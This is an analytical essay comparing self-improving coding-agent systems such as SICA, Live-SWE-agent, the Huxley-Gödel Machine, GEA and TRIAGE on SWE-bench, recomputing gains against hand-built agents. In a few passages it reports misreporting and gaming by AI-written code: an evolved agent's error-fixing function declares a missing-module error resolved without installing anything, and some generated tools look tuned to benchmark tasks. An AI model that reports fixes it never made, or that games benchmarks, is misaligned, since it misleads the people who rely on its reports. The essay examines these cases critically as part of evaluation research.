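Finding definitions is a standard function of code editors, and the README mentions two technologies for it, tree-sitter and LSP. A 20-point effect would be surprisingly large, because SWE-agent's search commands raised its score by only 2.3 points. The 27% before the change may also have been unusually low.

At iteration 13, the SWE-bench score fell from 44% to 27%, about 2.5 standard errors by Wang's rule. The new feature saved tokens by including less surrounding code in diffs. The file-editing score fell too, so the change may have made edits less reliable. Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect in their small model, which scored 54.4% with at least three lines of context around each change and 45.7% with as little context as possible. Their result applies directly to SICA only if the model had to write the shortened diffs. If SICA merely showed the model shorter diffs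 after an edit, the model would have had less information for its next step.

SICA probably recovered quickly to 53% because it went back to the iteration 12 agent, which lacked the bad change made at iteration 13, and not because of the small change at iteration 14. SICA always modifies the best agent so far. If the four benchmarks count equally and timeouts are ignored, the published averages give iteration 12 a utility of about 0.67 and iteration 13 about 0.63. The symbol locator that SICA improved at iteration 14 also dates from iteration 12.

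By the same calculation, iteration 4 ranked below iteration 3 (0.57 compared with 0.60), although it scored 16 points higher on SWE-bench. It was slower, cost more and did worse on LiveCodeBench. A search that rewarded only SWE-bench scores might have proceeded differently.

### The time limit and the early gains

Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that their five-minute limit may have made the first scores lower than one would expect from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, especially on long tasks such as SWE-bench's. They say "much of the initial improvement" came from features that made file editing faster and the agent cheaper, which SWE-bench scores do not normally reflect to the same degree. The 17% therefore measures how well the agent worked under the five-minute limit, and much of the gain came from finishing within it more often.

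The average running times give this account only weak support. The agent took 130 seconds per problem at the start, 127 at iteration 3, 148 at iteration 4, and an average of about 114 over iterations 10–15. But these figures cover all four benchmarks, and an agent that edits faster may use the saved time for testing. The share of SWE-bench runs that timed out at each iteration would be much better evidence, but the published table does not include it.

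Other researchers don't always mention the limit when they cite the result. For example, *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports the rise from 17% to 53% in its review of related work without mentioning the limit, next to results from systems that ran under different conditions.

### Little improvement on reasoning tasks

Robeyns and colleagues also tried SICA on competition mathematics (AIME 2024) and science questions (GPQA Diamond), where a better file editor helps little. The search hardly improved on the starting system's 76%, although it added a geometry specialist, a symbolic calculator and several ways of checking answers.

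Limited room for improvement does not fully explain this. o3-mini alone averaged 83% with high reasoning effort, so the agent might have gained several points by passing every question to its o3-mini sub-agent and submitting the answer. The search did not find this simple change. It seems to have worked much better when the starting agent had an obvious fault that slowed it down, although one run on two benchmarks is limited evidence.

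### A rough recovered share

With the same main model, Anthropic's agent solved 49% of the full SWE-bench Verified benchmark and OpenHands solved 53%. Using SICA's best score, Anthropic's agent gives a recovered share of:

(49 − 17) / (53 − 17) = 0.89

OpenHands gives:

(53 − 17) / (53 − 17) = 1.00

Using the 51% scored by SICA's last agent, instead of the best score of 53%, would raise the shares to 0.94 and 1.06. By all four estimates, recovery appears to account for most or all of the gain. The first two estimates have standard errors of about 0.2 each, so values from roughly 0.5 to 1.4 are plausible. They are also probably too low, because the 53% is the highest of 15 scores and so is likely a little too high.

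The different task samples add to the uncertainty. An agent that solves 49% of all 500 tasks could easily solve from 36% to 62% of a random 50. Nobody has published the hand-built agents' scores on SICA's sample, so the share on those 50 tasks could be almost 0.4 higher or lower than the first estimate.

The time limit is a bigger problem for the comparison. Anthropic's agent had no such limit, and few of its runs with hundreds of turns would finish in five minutes. If Anthropic's agent solved only 35% of the tasks under SICA's limit, the recovered share would fall to 0.5, and SICA would deserve credit for a scaffold that works well under time pressure. But SICA's starting agent might also score far above 17% without the limit, which would erase much of the gain.

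Two runs on the same 50 tasks would help settle this. One would give SICA's starting agent a standard string-replacement tool and change nothing else, and the other would run Anthropic's agent under the 300-second limit. With the cost capped at $10 per problem, each run would cost at most $500. If the modified starting agent scored close to 50%, the added tool would account for nearly the whole improvement.

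## Live-SWE-agent: starting from a bash-only agent that already scores well

SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine both started with a file editor that could limit the model. mini-SWE-agent has no file editor, yet it scores well on SWE-bench Verified. *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built on it to make an agent that writes its own tools while it works on a task. This agent gained 3 to 5 points, while the two earlier systems gained 30 or more.

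### A hundred lines of code and a long prompt

mini-SWE-agent comes from the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench and SWE-agent. According to PyPI's *Nano SWE Agent* page, the agent itself takes about 100 lines of Python, plus another 100 or so for the environment, the model connection and the start script. (Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the whole package at about 9,000 lines, so the famous figure covers only the core.)

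At each step, the model writes a short explanation and exactly one shell command. The agent runs the command in a new shell and adds the output to the conversation. If the reply contains no command or more than one, the model gets a reminder of the format. If the output reaches 10,000 characters, the model sees only the first and last 5,000, with a warning. The agent never summarizes or shortens the conversation.

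The code is tiny, but the prompt for SWE-bench is detailed. The version that SWE-bench (2025) published recommends nearly the same five steps as Anthropic's prompt, rules out changes to tests and configuration files, and includes working examples of `sed` edits and of a command that prints selected lines with their numbers. The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent had one more tool but almost none of this advice.

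The limits are also generous. An agent may take up to 250 steps and spend up to $3 on a task, while most models that solve a task need fewer than 50 steps. A slow edit is therefore much less likely to end a promising attempt than under SICA's five-minute limit.

Such a simple agent would have done worse in early 2024. In a post announcing the bash-only leaderboard, the SWE-bench team (2025) recalled that models of that time would repeat a failed command unchanged, assume that a command without output had never run, or get the whitespace in their edits wrong. Developers built complicated scaffolds to work around these habits. AI companies have since trained their models to act as agents, and the team found that much of the added scaffolding was no longer necessary.

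Scores from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* and Vals AI show how the advantage of fuller scaffolds shrank and then disappeared:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Fuller scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2–63.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 70.4–72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 76.2–76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 85.8% |

The fuller scaffolds may have scored lower because they stopped sooner, so the last two rows don't prove that extra tools do harm. Claude Opus 4.8 spent over nine minutes and $1.92 per task in mini-SWE-agent, compared with a little over two minutes and $0.67 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent.

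### Few tools without a weak agent

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8% and the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent scored 19.0%, but the first score covers all 500 tasks and the second only 200 of them. mini-SWE-agent solved 264 tasks. To do no better than the other agent on those 200, it would have had to solve only 38 of them (19%) and 226 of the remaining 300 (75%). OpenHands's scores on the same two groups differed by about 3 points, so the 200 tasks may be somewhat harder, but not nearly enough to explain the gap.

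*SWE-ABS* (2026), a study of stricter tests for the benchmark, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 10.2%, not 52.8%, in its copy of the bash-only leaderboard. The lower score seems much more likely to come from incomplete results or a copying error than to be correct. It would put the model far below the older GPT-4o, at 23.2%, and more than 50 points below Claude Sonnet 4, whereas 52.8% fits the scores of neighboring models. If 10.2% were correct, mini-SWE-agent would be the weaker of the two agents.

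An agent with few tools is not necessarily weak. With a model from early 2025, a shell and good instructions were enough to solve more than half the tasks.

Human design also doesn't guarantee a strong agent. On a random sample of 50 tasks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 50% for SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for a general-purpose agent with the same model. With o4-mini at low reasoning effort, SWE-agent scored 54% and the general-purpose agent 6%. Comparison with a weak hand-built agent makes recovery look small, because the search has little to catch up on. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Darwin Gödel Machine's recovered share would be about 0.77 using SWE-agent's 50% but 0.17 using the general-purpose agent's 26%, ignoring the different task samples.

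### An agent that writes tools during a task

Live-SWE-agent is mini-SWE-agent with two additions to its text. The first is a section in the opening prompt that explains how to write a tool, which here means a Python script that the agent saves to disk and runs from the shell. The second is a reminder after each command, which asks the model to reflect on its steps so far and decide whether a new tool would help. (If a command's output is too long, the model instead gets a suggestion to narrow its search or write a tool that shows fewer lines.)

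The loop that runs the agent stays the same, and the agent starts each task without the tools it wrote for earlier ones. Live-SWE-agent keeps no archive of agents, scores no candidates and does no search before the benchmark begins. Its "evolution" is much more limited than that of the Darwin Gödel Machine, where a successful change to the agent's code could benefit every later task. Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools between tasks as future work.

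The paper's best example of a tool made by the agent is an editor. It can replace a passage within a range of lines, insert text or delete a line, and it prints a message about the result. `sed` gives the model much less feedback. Suppose the model tries to change `timeout = 30`, but the file contains `timeout=30` without spaces. The `sed` command changes nothing but still returns a success code, and the model gets the same empty output as after a correct edit. It may then rerun its test script, find that the bug remains and abandon a correct diagnosis. The agent's own editor prints a warning that it could not find the old text, so the model can fix the edit immediately.

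The design resembles Anthropic's 2024 string-replacement editor, but the code excerpt that Xia and colleagues print doesn't check whether a passage occurs more than once.

The idea of writing an editor came from the researchers, whose prompt includes the instruction "You should at least create a simple edit tool". Their prompt also leaves out the `sed` editing examples that are in the prompt SWE-bench published. The researchers knew which feature was missing, and the model wrote the code for it. Restoring a known feature is therefore part of the method's design, although the model has to do it again for every task.

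Other tools are more original. One search script skips irrelevant folders, shows the lines around each match and stops after 20 results, so the model doesn't have to combine several shell commands. For an issue in a library catalog project, the agent wrote a script that converts MARC files, which store catalog records in a binary format, into readable text. The developer of a general coding agent would probably not think to include such a script. Xia and colleagues argue that the agent has to create such tools during the task, because it learns what it needs only after it starts work on the problem.

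### Gains of 3 to 5 points

Xia and colleagues ran Live-SWE-agent on all 500 tasks with four models and one attempt per task. They took mini-SWE-agent's scores from published results instead of running it again. Vals AI has also tested mini-SWE-agent with these models, which gives a second baseline:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Gain in points | mini-SWE-agent, Vals AI's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
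| GPT-5-mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 3.4 | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | 4.8 | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 | 76.4% |

If the two scores for a model are independent, each gain has a standard error of about 3 points, so none of the four is convincing by itself. The true standard error is probably closer to 2 points because both agents attempted the same tasks, but even then only the gain with Claude 4.5 Sonnet is more than twice its standard error. However, all four gains are positive, and their average of about 3.7 points is harder to explain by chance.

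The second baseline, Vals AI's scores, gives weaker evidence of improvement. The average gain falls to 2.0 points, and with GPT-5 the plain agent scores slightly higher. The settings differed, since Vals AI allowed the longest possible responses and ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet in its thinking mode. But because the gain changes this much with the choice of baseline run, the two agents need a new comparison, with several runs of each under the same settings.

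The best evidence that writing tools does help comes from stricter grading, though it covers only one model. *SWE-ABS* used a model to write additional tests, including tests that catch deliberately flawed patches, and strengthened 251 of the 500 tasks. With Gemini 3 Pro, Live-SWE-agent then scored 65.4% and mini-SWE-agent 56.8%. The gap of 8.6 points is nearly three times its standard error, even without allowing for the fact that both agents attempted the same tasks. Apparently, more of mini-SWE-agent's patches had passed the original tests without fully fixing the issue. Perhaps scripts for inspecting a problem lead the model to a more complete fix.

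The extra work added little to the average cost per task, which rose from $0.56 to $0.68 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and fell by a cent with GPT-5. The gains therefore don't come from making several attempts at each task, whereas some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains did.

Hand-built agents with an ordinary editor did about as well as Live-SWE-agent. Anthropic's shell-and-editor agent scored 77.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost 2 points above Live-SWE-agent, and OpenHands scored 71.8% with GPT-5, 3.4 points above it. With Gemini 3 Pro, Live-SWE-agent leads the vendor's scaffold by 1.2 points. Dividing each hand-built agent's lead over mini-SWE-agent by Live-SWE-agent's gain gives recovered shares of about 1.4 (6.6/4.8), 2.0 (6.8/3.4) and 0.6 (2.0/3.2). These shares are extremely noisy because the gains are so small. On the 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the harder successor benchmark, Live-SWE-agent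 solved 45.8% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, compared with 43.6% for SWE-agent, which has hand-built viewing and editing tools. That difference is smaller than its standard error. Writing tools from scratch seems to bring a shell-only agent roughly level with agents that already have them.

### What the ablations add

To see which addition mattered, Xia and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 50 random tasks:

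| Version | Score | Tools written per task |
|---|---|---|
| No tool writing (plain mini-SWE-agent) | 62.0% | 0 |
| Tool instructions in the prompt only | 64.0% | 2.92 |
| Tool instructions and reminders | 76.0% | 3.28 |

With the instructions alone, the agent solved one more task than the plain agent, and adding the reminders raised the total by another six. Xia and colleagues conclude that the reminders lead the agent to write tools that suit the issue better. They may be right, but the number of tools hardly changed while the score rose by 12 points. Being asked to look back over its steps might help a model even if it never writes a tool. Testing a reminder that mentions reflection but not tools would separate the two effects.

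The size of the jump is also doubtful. The full version beat the plain agent by 14 points on these 50 tasks but by only 4.8 on all 500. With only 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference is up to 9 points.

The benefit also varied with the model. On the same 50 tasks, GPT-5 gained 8 points and three Claude models gained 4, 6 and 14, while GPT-5-mini lost 2. GPT-5-nano, which didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop, fell from 44% to 14%. Similarly, STOP's self-improvement in 2023 worked with GPT-4 but rarely with GPT-3.5.

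### Why the gains were not 30 points

One explanation is that the starting agent had no serious faults to repair. Another is that stronger models leave fewer failed tasks that a better scaffold could solve.

Headroom must matter somewhat, because an agent that already solves 74% of the tasks can't gain 30 points. But a large difference remains when each gain is measured as a share of the tasks that the starting agent failed. By that measure, Live-SWE-agent gained between 8% and 16%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 38% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of Live-SWE-agent's four models, GPT-5-mini had the most room to improve, yet it gained no more than Gemini 3 Pro, which had the least. This last comparison is less informative because a weaker model may also write worse tools.

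Most of the difference between the 30-point and 5-point gains probably comes from the quality of the starting agent. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet support this explanation because they compare agents that use the same model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved agent scored less than 7 points above mini-SWE-agent with that model, so a search that started from mini-SWE-agent and reached the same score would have gained only a little more than Live-SWE-agent did.

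Many of the remaining failures also had little to do with the scaffold. Newer models have since scored up to 97.0% in plain mini-SWE-agent, although some of them may have memorized the original fixes. In a test described in its *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, Verdent stripped its own agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, down to a shell and basic tools for reading, writing and editing files, and the score changed very little. Verdent takes this as a sign that the benchmark isn't sensitive to tool design, but the stripped agent still had an editor, which Live-SWE-agent has to write for itself.

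Xia and colleagues expect their method to work with any scaffold, but they built it only on mini-SWE-agent. The natural next experiment is to add the same instructions and reminders to SWE-agent or OpenHands. If the gain disappeared, that would mean most of it had come from writing an editor, which those agents already have. If 3 or 4 points remained, they would have come from the reminders or from the tools the agent writes for particular issues, and the method would have improved on a strong hand-built agent.

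## The Huxley-Gödel Machine and Group-Evolving Agents

Live-SWE-agent began with a shell-only agent that already worked well. Two other systems started from the Darwin Gödel Machine's two-tool agent and tried to search from it more effectively. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) rates each agent by its descendants' results. In GEA, the system described in *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), several parent agents share their experience. The README of the *Huxley-Gödel Machine* repository credits the Darwin Gödel Machine's code, as does GEA's repository, *Group Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026).

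### Rating an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favors parents with high scores of their own. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent's score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Their search instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, which together form a "clade":

clade estimate = tasks solved in the clade / tasks attempted in the clade

Suppose agent A solved 15 of 25 tasks and its children solved 20 of 60, while agent B solved 10 of 25 and its children solved 40 of 60. A's own score is higher, at 60% to B's 40%. The clade estimates, which combine each agent's results with its children's, are 35/85 (41%) for A and 50/85 (59%) for B, so the search is more likely to modify B next. It randomly draws a plausible success rate for each clade and picks the clade with the highest draw, so it sometimes picks clades with few results.

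The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates creating agents from testing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests every new agent on at least 10 tasks straight away, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one task at a time, mostly on agents that are doing well. It creates a new agent only when the current number of agents is no higher than N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, that limit is about 55 agents.

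On SWE-bench tasks, the clade estimate correlated at 0.78 with the best score among an agent's descendants, compared with 0.44 for SICA's criterion and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. These correlations give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weighting, they are 0.51, 0.44 and 0.41, so the clade estimate's advantage on SWE-bench may be small. On Polyglot, its advantage is large with or without the weighting.

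### Three searches on 60 tasks

Wang and colleagues compared their search with SICA's and the Darwin Gödel Machine's. All three began with the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent. The researchers kept its shell and file editor but made what they call minor changes: different API support, a timeout option and a limit on the length of the model's interactions. On SWE-bench, they used GPT-5 to modify the agents and GPT-5 mini to solve the tasks. On Polyglot, they used a large and a small version of the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder for the same two roles.

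The "SICA" in this comparison therefore used only SICA's search strategy and did not start with the sub-agents and overseer that Robeyns and colleagues had built.

| Search | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Gain in tasks | Polyglot | Gain in exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 24 (40.0%) | | 12 (20.3%) | |
| SICA | 30 (50.0%) | 6 | 15 (25.4%) | 3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 32 (53.3%) | 8 | 16 (27.1%) | 4 |
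| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 34 (56.7%) | 10 | 18 (30.5%) | 6 |

The Polyglot counts assume 59 exercises, which fits all four percentages.

On SWE-bench, each search is only two tasks ahead of the next, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine and SICA are four tasks apart. Three equally good agents would often differ by this much. If any two of them had different results on a fifth of the tasks, as Anthropic's agent and OpenHands did on the full benchmark, the best and worst of the three would differ by about four tasks on average.

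Confirming a lead this small would take far more testing than Wang and colleagues did, since they gave an agent each task at most once. Detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs of all 500 tasks, according to a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues reported in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so a lead of 3.3 points would take about three full runs, or about 27 runs of 60 tasks.

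The searches also vary by chance, and the ranking is based on one run of each. SICA's run ended early because, after 360 of its 800 task attempts, its prompts kept overflowing the model's context window and it made no further progress.

The gain over the starting agent is better supported. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's gain of ten tasks is probably between two and three standard errors, though some of it may come from selecting the best agent on the same 60 tasks. Its gain of six Polyglot exercises is weaker evidence.

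The clearest difference is in computing time. On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 347, compared with 572 for SICA and 2,385 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some of the reduction probably comes from starting a new job whenever a processor is free, which the other searches could also do.

The comparison doesn't include a hand-built agent. Xia and colleagues later reported that Live-SWE-agent solved 39 of the same 60 tasks (65.0%), five more than the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent. They probably used GPT-5 mini, because the score is close to Live-SWE-agent's full-benchmark result with that model. Its hand-built parent, mini-SWE-agent, scored 59.8% with GPT-5 mini on all 500 tasks, which gives the Huxley-Gödel Machine a rough recovered share of:

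(59.8 − 40.0) / (56.7 − 40.0) = 1.19

The standard error is about 0.5, and the tasks differ. Still, there is no sign that any of the three searches produced an agent better than a simple hand-built one.

### A barer agent that scored higher

For a longer search on the full benchmark, Wang and colleagues removed the starting agent's file editor, leaving only the shell, so that the search would begin with as little human design as possible. They also raised the time limit from one hour to five. This agent solved 53.2% of the 500 tasks with GPT-5 mini, while the version with both tools had solved 40.0% of the 60. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) wrote that they had adjusted the agent "so that it yields an improved accuracy".

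This comes close to one of the missing tests of the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent, which was to remove its editor and see whether the score rose. The result suggests that the whole-file editor was worse than no editor. But the longer time limit and different tasks may explain some of the 13-point difference, which has a standard error of almost 7 points.

The search then made 8,000 task attempts, enough for about 220 agents under its own rule, and its best agent solved 61.4%. The gain was 8.2 points, half the gain on the 60 tasks. With mini-SWE-agent as the hand-built agent, the recovered share is:

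(59.8 − 53.2) / (61.4 − 53.2) = 0.80

The share rises to 0.93 if we use the 60.8% from Vals AI's run of mini-SWE-agent. The standard error is about 0.35 if the scores are independent, so the data are consistent with anything from mostly improvement to pure recovery.

Wang and colleagues write that their agent surpassed the best human-designed agent using GPT-5 mini on the SWE-bench leaderboard. Its lead over mini-SWE-agent is only 8 tasks, or 1.6 points, which is less than the likely standard error of about 2 points. The search also used those tasks to choose the agent. By Bjarnason and colleagues' figures, confirming a 1.6-point lead would take about 14 runs of each agent. SWE-bench put the cost of reproducing its mini-SWE-agent results with GPT-5 mini at $18, so 14 runs of mini-SWE-agent would cost about $250.

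Some of the code the searches produced looks more useful than it is. Wang and colleagues print part of a modification that lets an agent make several changes to itself in one step. One of its functions is supposed to diagnose and fix errors, but when a Python module is missing, it only writes a message that it "would attempt" an installation and then reports the error as resolved.

### The claim of human-level design

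The evidence for the claim of "human-level coding agent development" in the paper's title comes from SWE-bench Lite, another set of GitHub issues. It has 300 tasks, 93 of which are also in SWE-bench Verified, leaving 207 that the search had never used.

| Agent | Model | 207 unseen tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent (shell only) | GPT-5 mini | 72 (34.8%) | 132 (44.0%) |
| SWE-agent | GPT-5 mini | 82 (39.6%) | 143 (47.6%) |
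| Evolved agent | GPT-5 mini | 83 (40.1%) | 147 (49.0%) |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 100 (48.3%) | 170 (56.7%) |
| Evolved agent | GPT-5 | 101 (48.8%) | 172 (57.3%) |

The abstract's claim rests on the last two rows. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet had the best officially checked score on the leaderboard, and the evolved agent with GPT-5 scored slightly higher. The two agents use different models, although the models score about the same in mini-SWE-agent. The order was reversed in the 2025 version of the paper, where the evolved agent solved 47.8% of the unseen tasks, one task fewer than SWE-agent.

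The three rows for GPT-5 mini make a much better comparison because they use the same model and tasks, and the search had not used 207 of those tasks. On these 207, the evolved agent solved 83, SWE-agent 82 and the starting agent 72. The recovered share is therefore (82 − 72) / (83 − 72), or 0.91, compared with 0.73 on all 300 tasks. Both shares are very uncertain, because the evolved agent's gain of 11 tasks is less than twice its likely standard error.

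SWE-agent may also have been at a slight disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues took the version submitted with Claude 4 Sonnet and replaced the model with GPT-5 mini without changing the configuration. Someone setting up SWE-agent for GPT-5 mini might have chosen different settings.

"Human-level" is a fair description if it means matching a well-known hand-built agent on new tasks, which is a real achievement for an automatic search. But the starting agent was only ten tasks behind SWE-agent, and the search ended about level with it. The leaderboard is also a limited measure of human ability, since it includes only agents that people had submitted and the SWE-bench team had checked. It had no checked entry with GPT-5 mini.

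### Parents that share their experience

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a useful change reaches only the descendants of the agent that made it. If one branch of the archive develops a good editor and another a good way to run tests, no agent gets both unless one branch reinvents the other's feature. Group-Evolving Agents (GEA) selects a group of parents and pools their records, including code changes, logs of failed tasks and test results. OpenAI's o1 reads the pooled records and proposes changes, so a child can adopt features from several branches.

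The best GEA agent drew on 17 earlier agents, while the best agent from a Darwin Gödel Machine search of the same size drew on nine. *Group-Evolving Agents* also lists nine important tools that the searches found. GEA's best agent had eight of them. The best Darwin Gödel Machine agent had five, although the four it lacked had appeared elsewhere in that search's archive.

Weng and colleagues' starting agent probably had the same two tools as before, since they kept the original folders for the starting agent and its tools. Their headline result is a rise from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine's search. But the 51-point gain compares scores from different models. The evolved agent scored 71.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the starting agent scored 36.0% with that model. Both searches used the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 at first and switched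 to Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the SWE-bench run. The 20.0% may be Haiku's score, or the researchers may have carried it over from the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, which has the same figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

With the model held fixed, the gain is 35 points. The model switch could also be a simple explanation for GEA's faster progress late in the run, which the paper attributes to the variety of agents built up by then. The switch can't explain GEA's lead, because both searches switched models.

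GEA's 71.0% and the Darwin Gödel Machine's 56.7% may come from different numbers of tasks. The chart that includes the 71.0% also shows a score of 31.5%, which is 63 out of 200 tasks but not a whole number out of 500. The 56.7% matches 34 out of 60 tasks, but no whole number out of 200 or 500. If GEA's agent attempted 200 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's attempted 60, the 14-point lead is about two standard errors. Sharing experience probably did help, since GEA's fifth-best agent scored 58.3% and the Darwin Gödel Machine's fifth-best scored 45.0%.

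### GEA against hand-built agents

*Group-Evolving Agents* uses OpenHands with GPT-5 as its hand-built comparison, and the scores are close: 71.0% for GEA and 71.8% for OpenHands. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model GEA used, mini-SWE-agent had scored 70.6% on the full benchmark and Anthropic's shell-and-editor agent 77.2%. The recovered shares are:

(70.6 − 36.0) / (71.0 − 36.0) = 0.99

(77.2 − 36.0) / (71.0 − 36.0) = 1.18

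Each has a standard error of slightly over 0.1, which doesn't account for the difference in tasks. The search added 9,663 lines of code and cost about $13,000, and the resulting agent performed about as well as one with a core of about 100 lines.

The gap between the starting agent and mini-SWE-agent was still 35 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from late 2025. Liu and Han found that newer models can cope well without an editor, but a bad editor could still hurt their performance.

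Some of the added code looks specific to the benchmark. One tool helps to debug docutils, the library that the documentation tool Sphinx is built on, and according to the paper it added 10 points. Sphinx supplied 25 of the first 60 tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine's set. If GEA used the same tasks, a docutils tool would have helped much more there than on most software. None of the six changes behind the Darwin Gödel Machine's own best agent resembled it. The largest single gain, 22 points, came from changes to how the agent handles tests, while three updates to the editing tools added only 8 points in total.

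The paper describes the improvements as "largely model-agnostic". The scores with other models don't support this well:

| Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent | mini-SWE-agent, Vals AI's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.0% | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.0% | 31.5% | 69.8% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 32.0% | Not available |

All three models gained, but the evolved agent with GPT-5.1 still scored 38 points below the shell-only agent that Vals AI tested. GPT-5.1 also scored no higher than the much older o3-mini, so something in the scaffold probably kept it from working properly. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine's experiments, the smaller GPT-5 mini solved 40.0% of 60 tasks in a slightly modified version of the same starting agent. That version changed the API support, which may have been more than a minor modification.

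On Polyglot, the headline gain is from 38.2% to 88.3%, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout it is from 59.6% to 88.0%. The hand-built comparison is Aider with GPT-5, which solved 52.0% on the first attempt. The starting agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 already beat that, so Aider's first attempt is a very weak standard. Since the models also differ, a recovered share would mean little.

The 88.0% score is surprisingly high for an agent that gets no feedback from the graded tests, since Aider's scores rise so much once a model has seen its test errors. It would be worth checking that none of the graded tests were in the agent's working copy before crediting the score to scaffold design.

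### Ranking searches from the same start

The searches in each study started from the same agent, so that agent's weak editor can't be the reason one search finished higher than another. The GEA study therefore provides reasonable evidence that its search is better than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine study provides good evidence that its search is faster.

The ranking holds only within each experiment, because the studies used different models and sometimes different tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search reached 50.0% in the original study, 53.3% in Wang and colleagues' comparison and 56.7% in the GEA study. The gap between GEA's 71.0% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 56.7% would mostly reflect the models used, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for GEA and GPT-5 mini for the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

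The ranking could also change with a better starting agent. A search that is good at finding and spreading obvious repairs will do well when the agent needs several of them, but it may have no advantage once the agent has them. Wang and colleagues ran their search from a stronger agent but did not run the other two searches from it.

The ranking also doesn't show whether any of the searches beats ordinary engineering, because the 60-task comparison didn't include a hand-built agent. Adding mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini would have cost only about $2.40, at the 4 cents per task that Xia and colleagues list.

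## TRIAGE: bare, hand-built and evolved agents compared side by side

Most of the recovered shares for earlier systems combine scores from different studies, with different tasks or limits. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang and colleagues compared a bare agent, mini-SWE-agent (a hand-built agent with only a shell) and an agent evolved by their system TRIAGE. They ran all three with the same tasks, model and limits, and repeated the comparison for eight programming languages and three models.

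### The tasks and limits

The tasks come from Multi-SWE-bench, which follows the SWE-bench format in several programming languages. For each language, Yang and colleagues drew 20 tasks for the search and held out 50 others for the final comparison. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. TRIAGE ran a three-round search for each of the 24 combinations of language and model. No agent run could exceed 80 steps or $1.50.

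According to the paper, each score averages three runs on every held-out task, but the scores appear to come from a smaller test. A C++ score of 12.9%, for example, matches 9 successes in 70 runs but no whole number of successes in the 150 runs the stated design implies. All the scores of the bare and evolved agents are consistent with two runs on each of 26 to 35 tasks per language. That makes 2,820 runs, exactly the number in the paper's accounts, whereas the stated design would need 7,200. The comparison is still fair, but the scores are noisier than the stated design suggests, with standard errors mostly between 6 and 9 points.

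The limits may have put mini-SWE-agent at a slight disadvantage, because its usual SWE-bench limits are much more generous, while TRIAGE had selected the evolved agents under the tighter ones. But the average run in the study took only 41 steps, so this probably mattered little.

### From a failed task to a tested edit

TRIAGE can edit four parts of the bare agent:

- The **prompt**, which the model reads at the start of every task.
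- **Hooks**, short pieces of code that run before a model call or after a command and can add a message to the conversation.
- **Memory**, a list of at most 12 general lessons of up to 400 characters each. TRIAGE rejects any lesson that names a particular task.
- **Tools**, scripts that the model can call from the shell.

The same model solves the tasks, diagnoses the failures and writes the edits. The search with Haiku 4.5 on C++ went like this:

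1. The bare agent solved 10% of the search tasks. In 16 of the 18 failures that TRIAGE diagnosed, the patch had changed test files.
2. Haiku read the logs, the patches and the grader's records. It found that the agent's fix was often right, but that the agent had also added its own test cases to existing test files. The grader adds the hidden tests as a second patch on top of the agent's. The two patches conflicted, no tests ran, and the task counted as failed.
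3. Haiku added a rule against changing test files to the prompt and the memory. It listed the tasks that should now pass and two that the rule might break.
4. The next round of testing gave a score of 62.5%.
5. Haiku then wrote a hook. If the recent messages suggest that the agent is about to submit and show no sign of a test run, the hook reminds it to build the project and run the failing test. The score rose to 72.5%.
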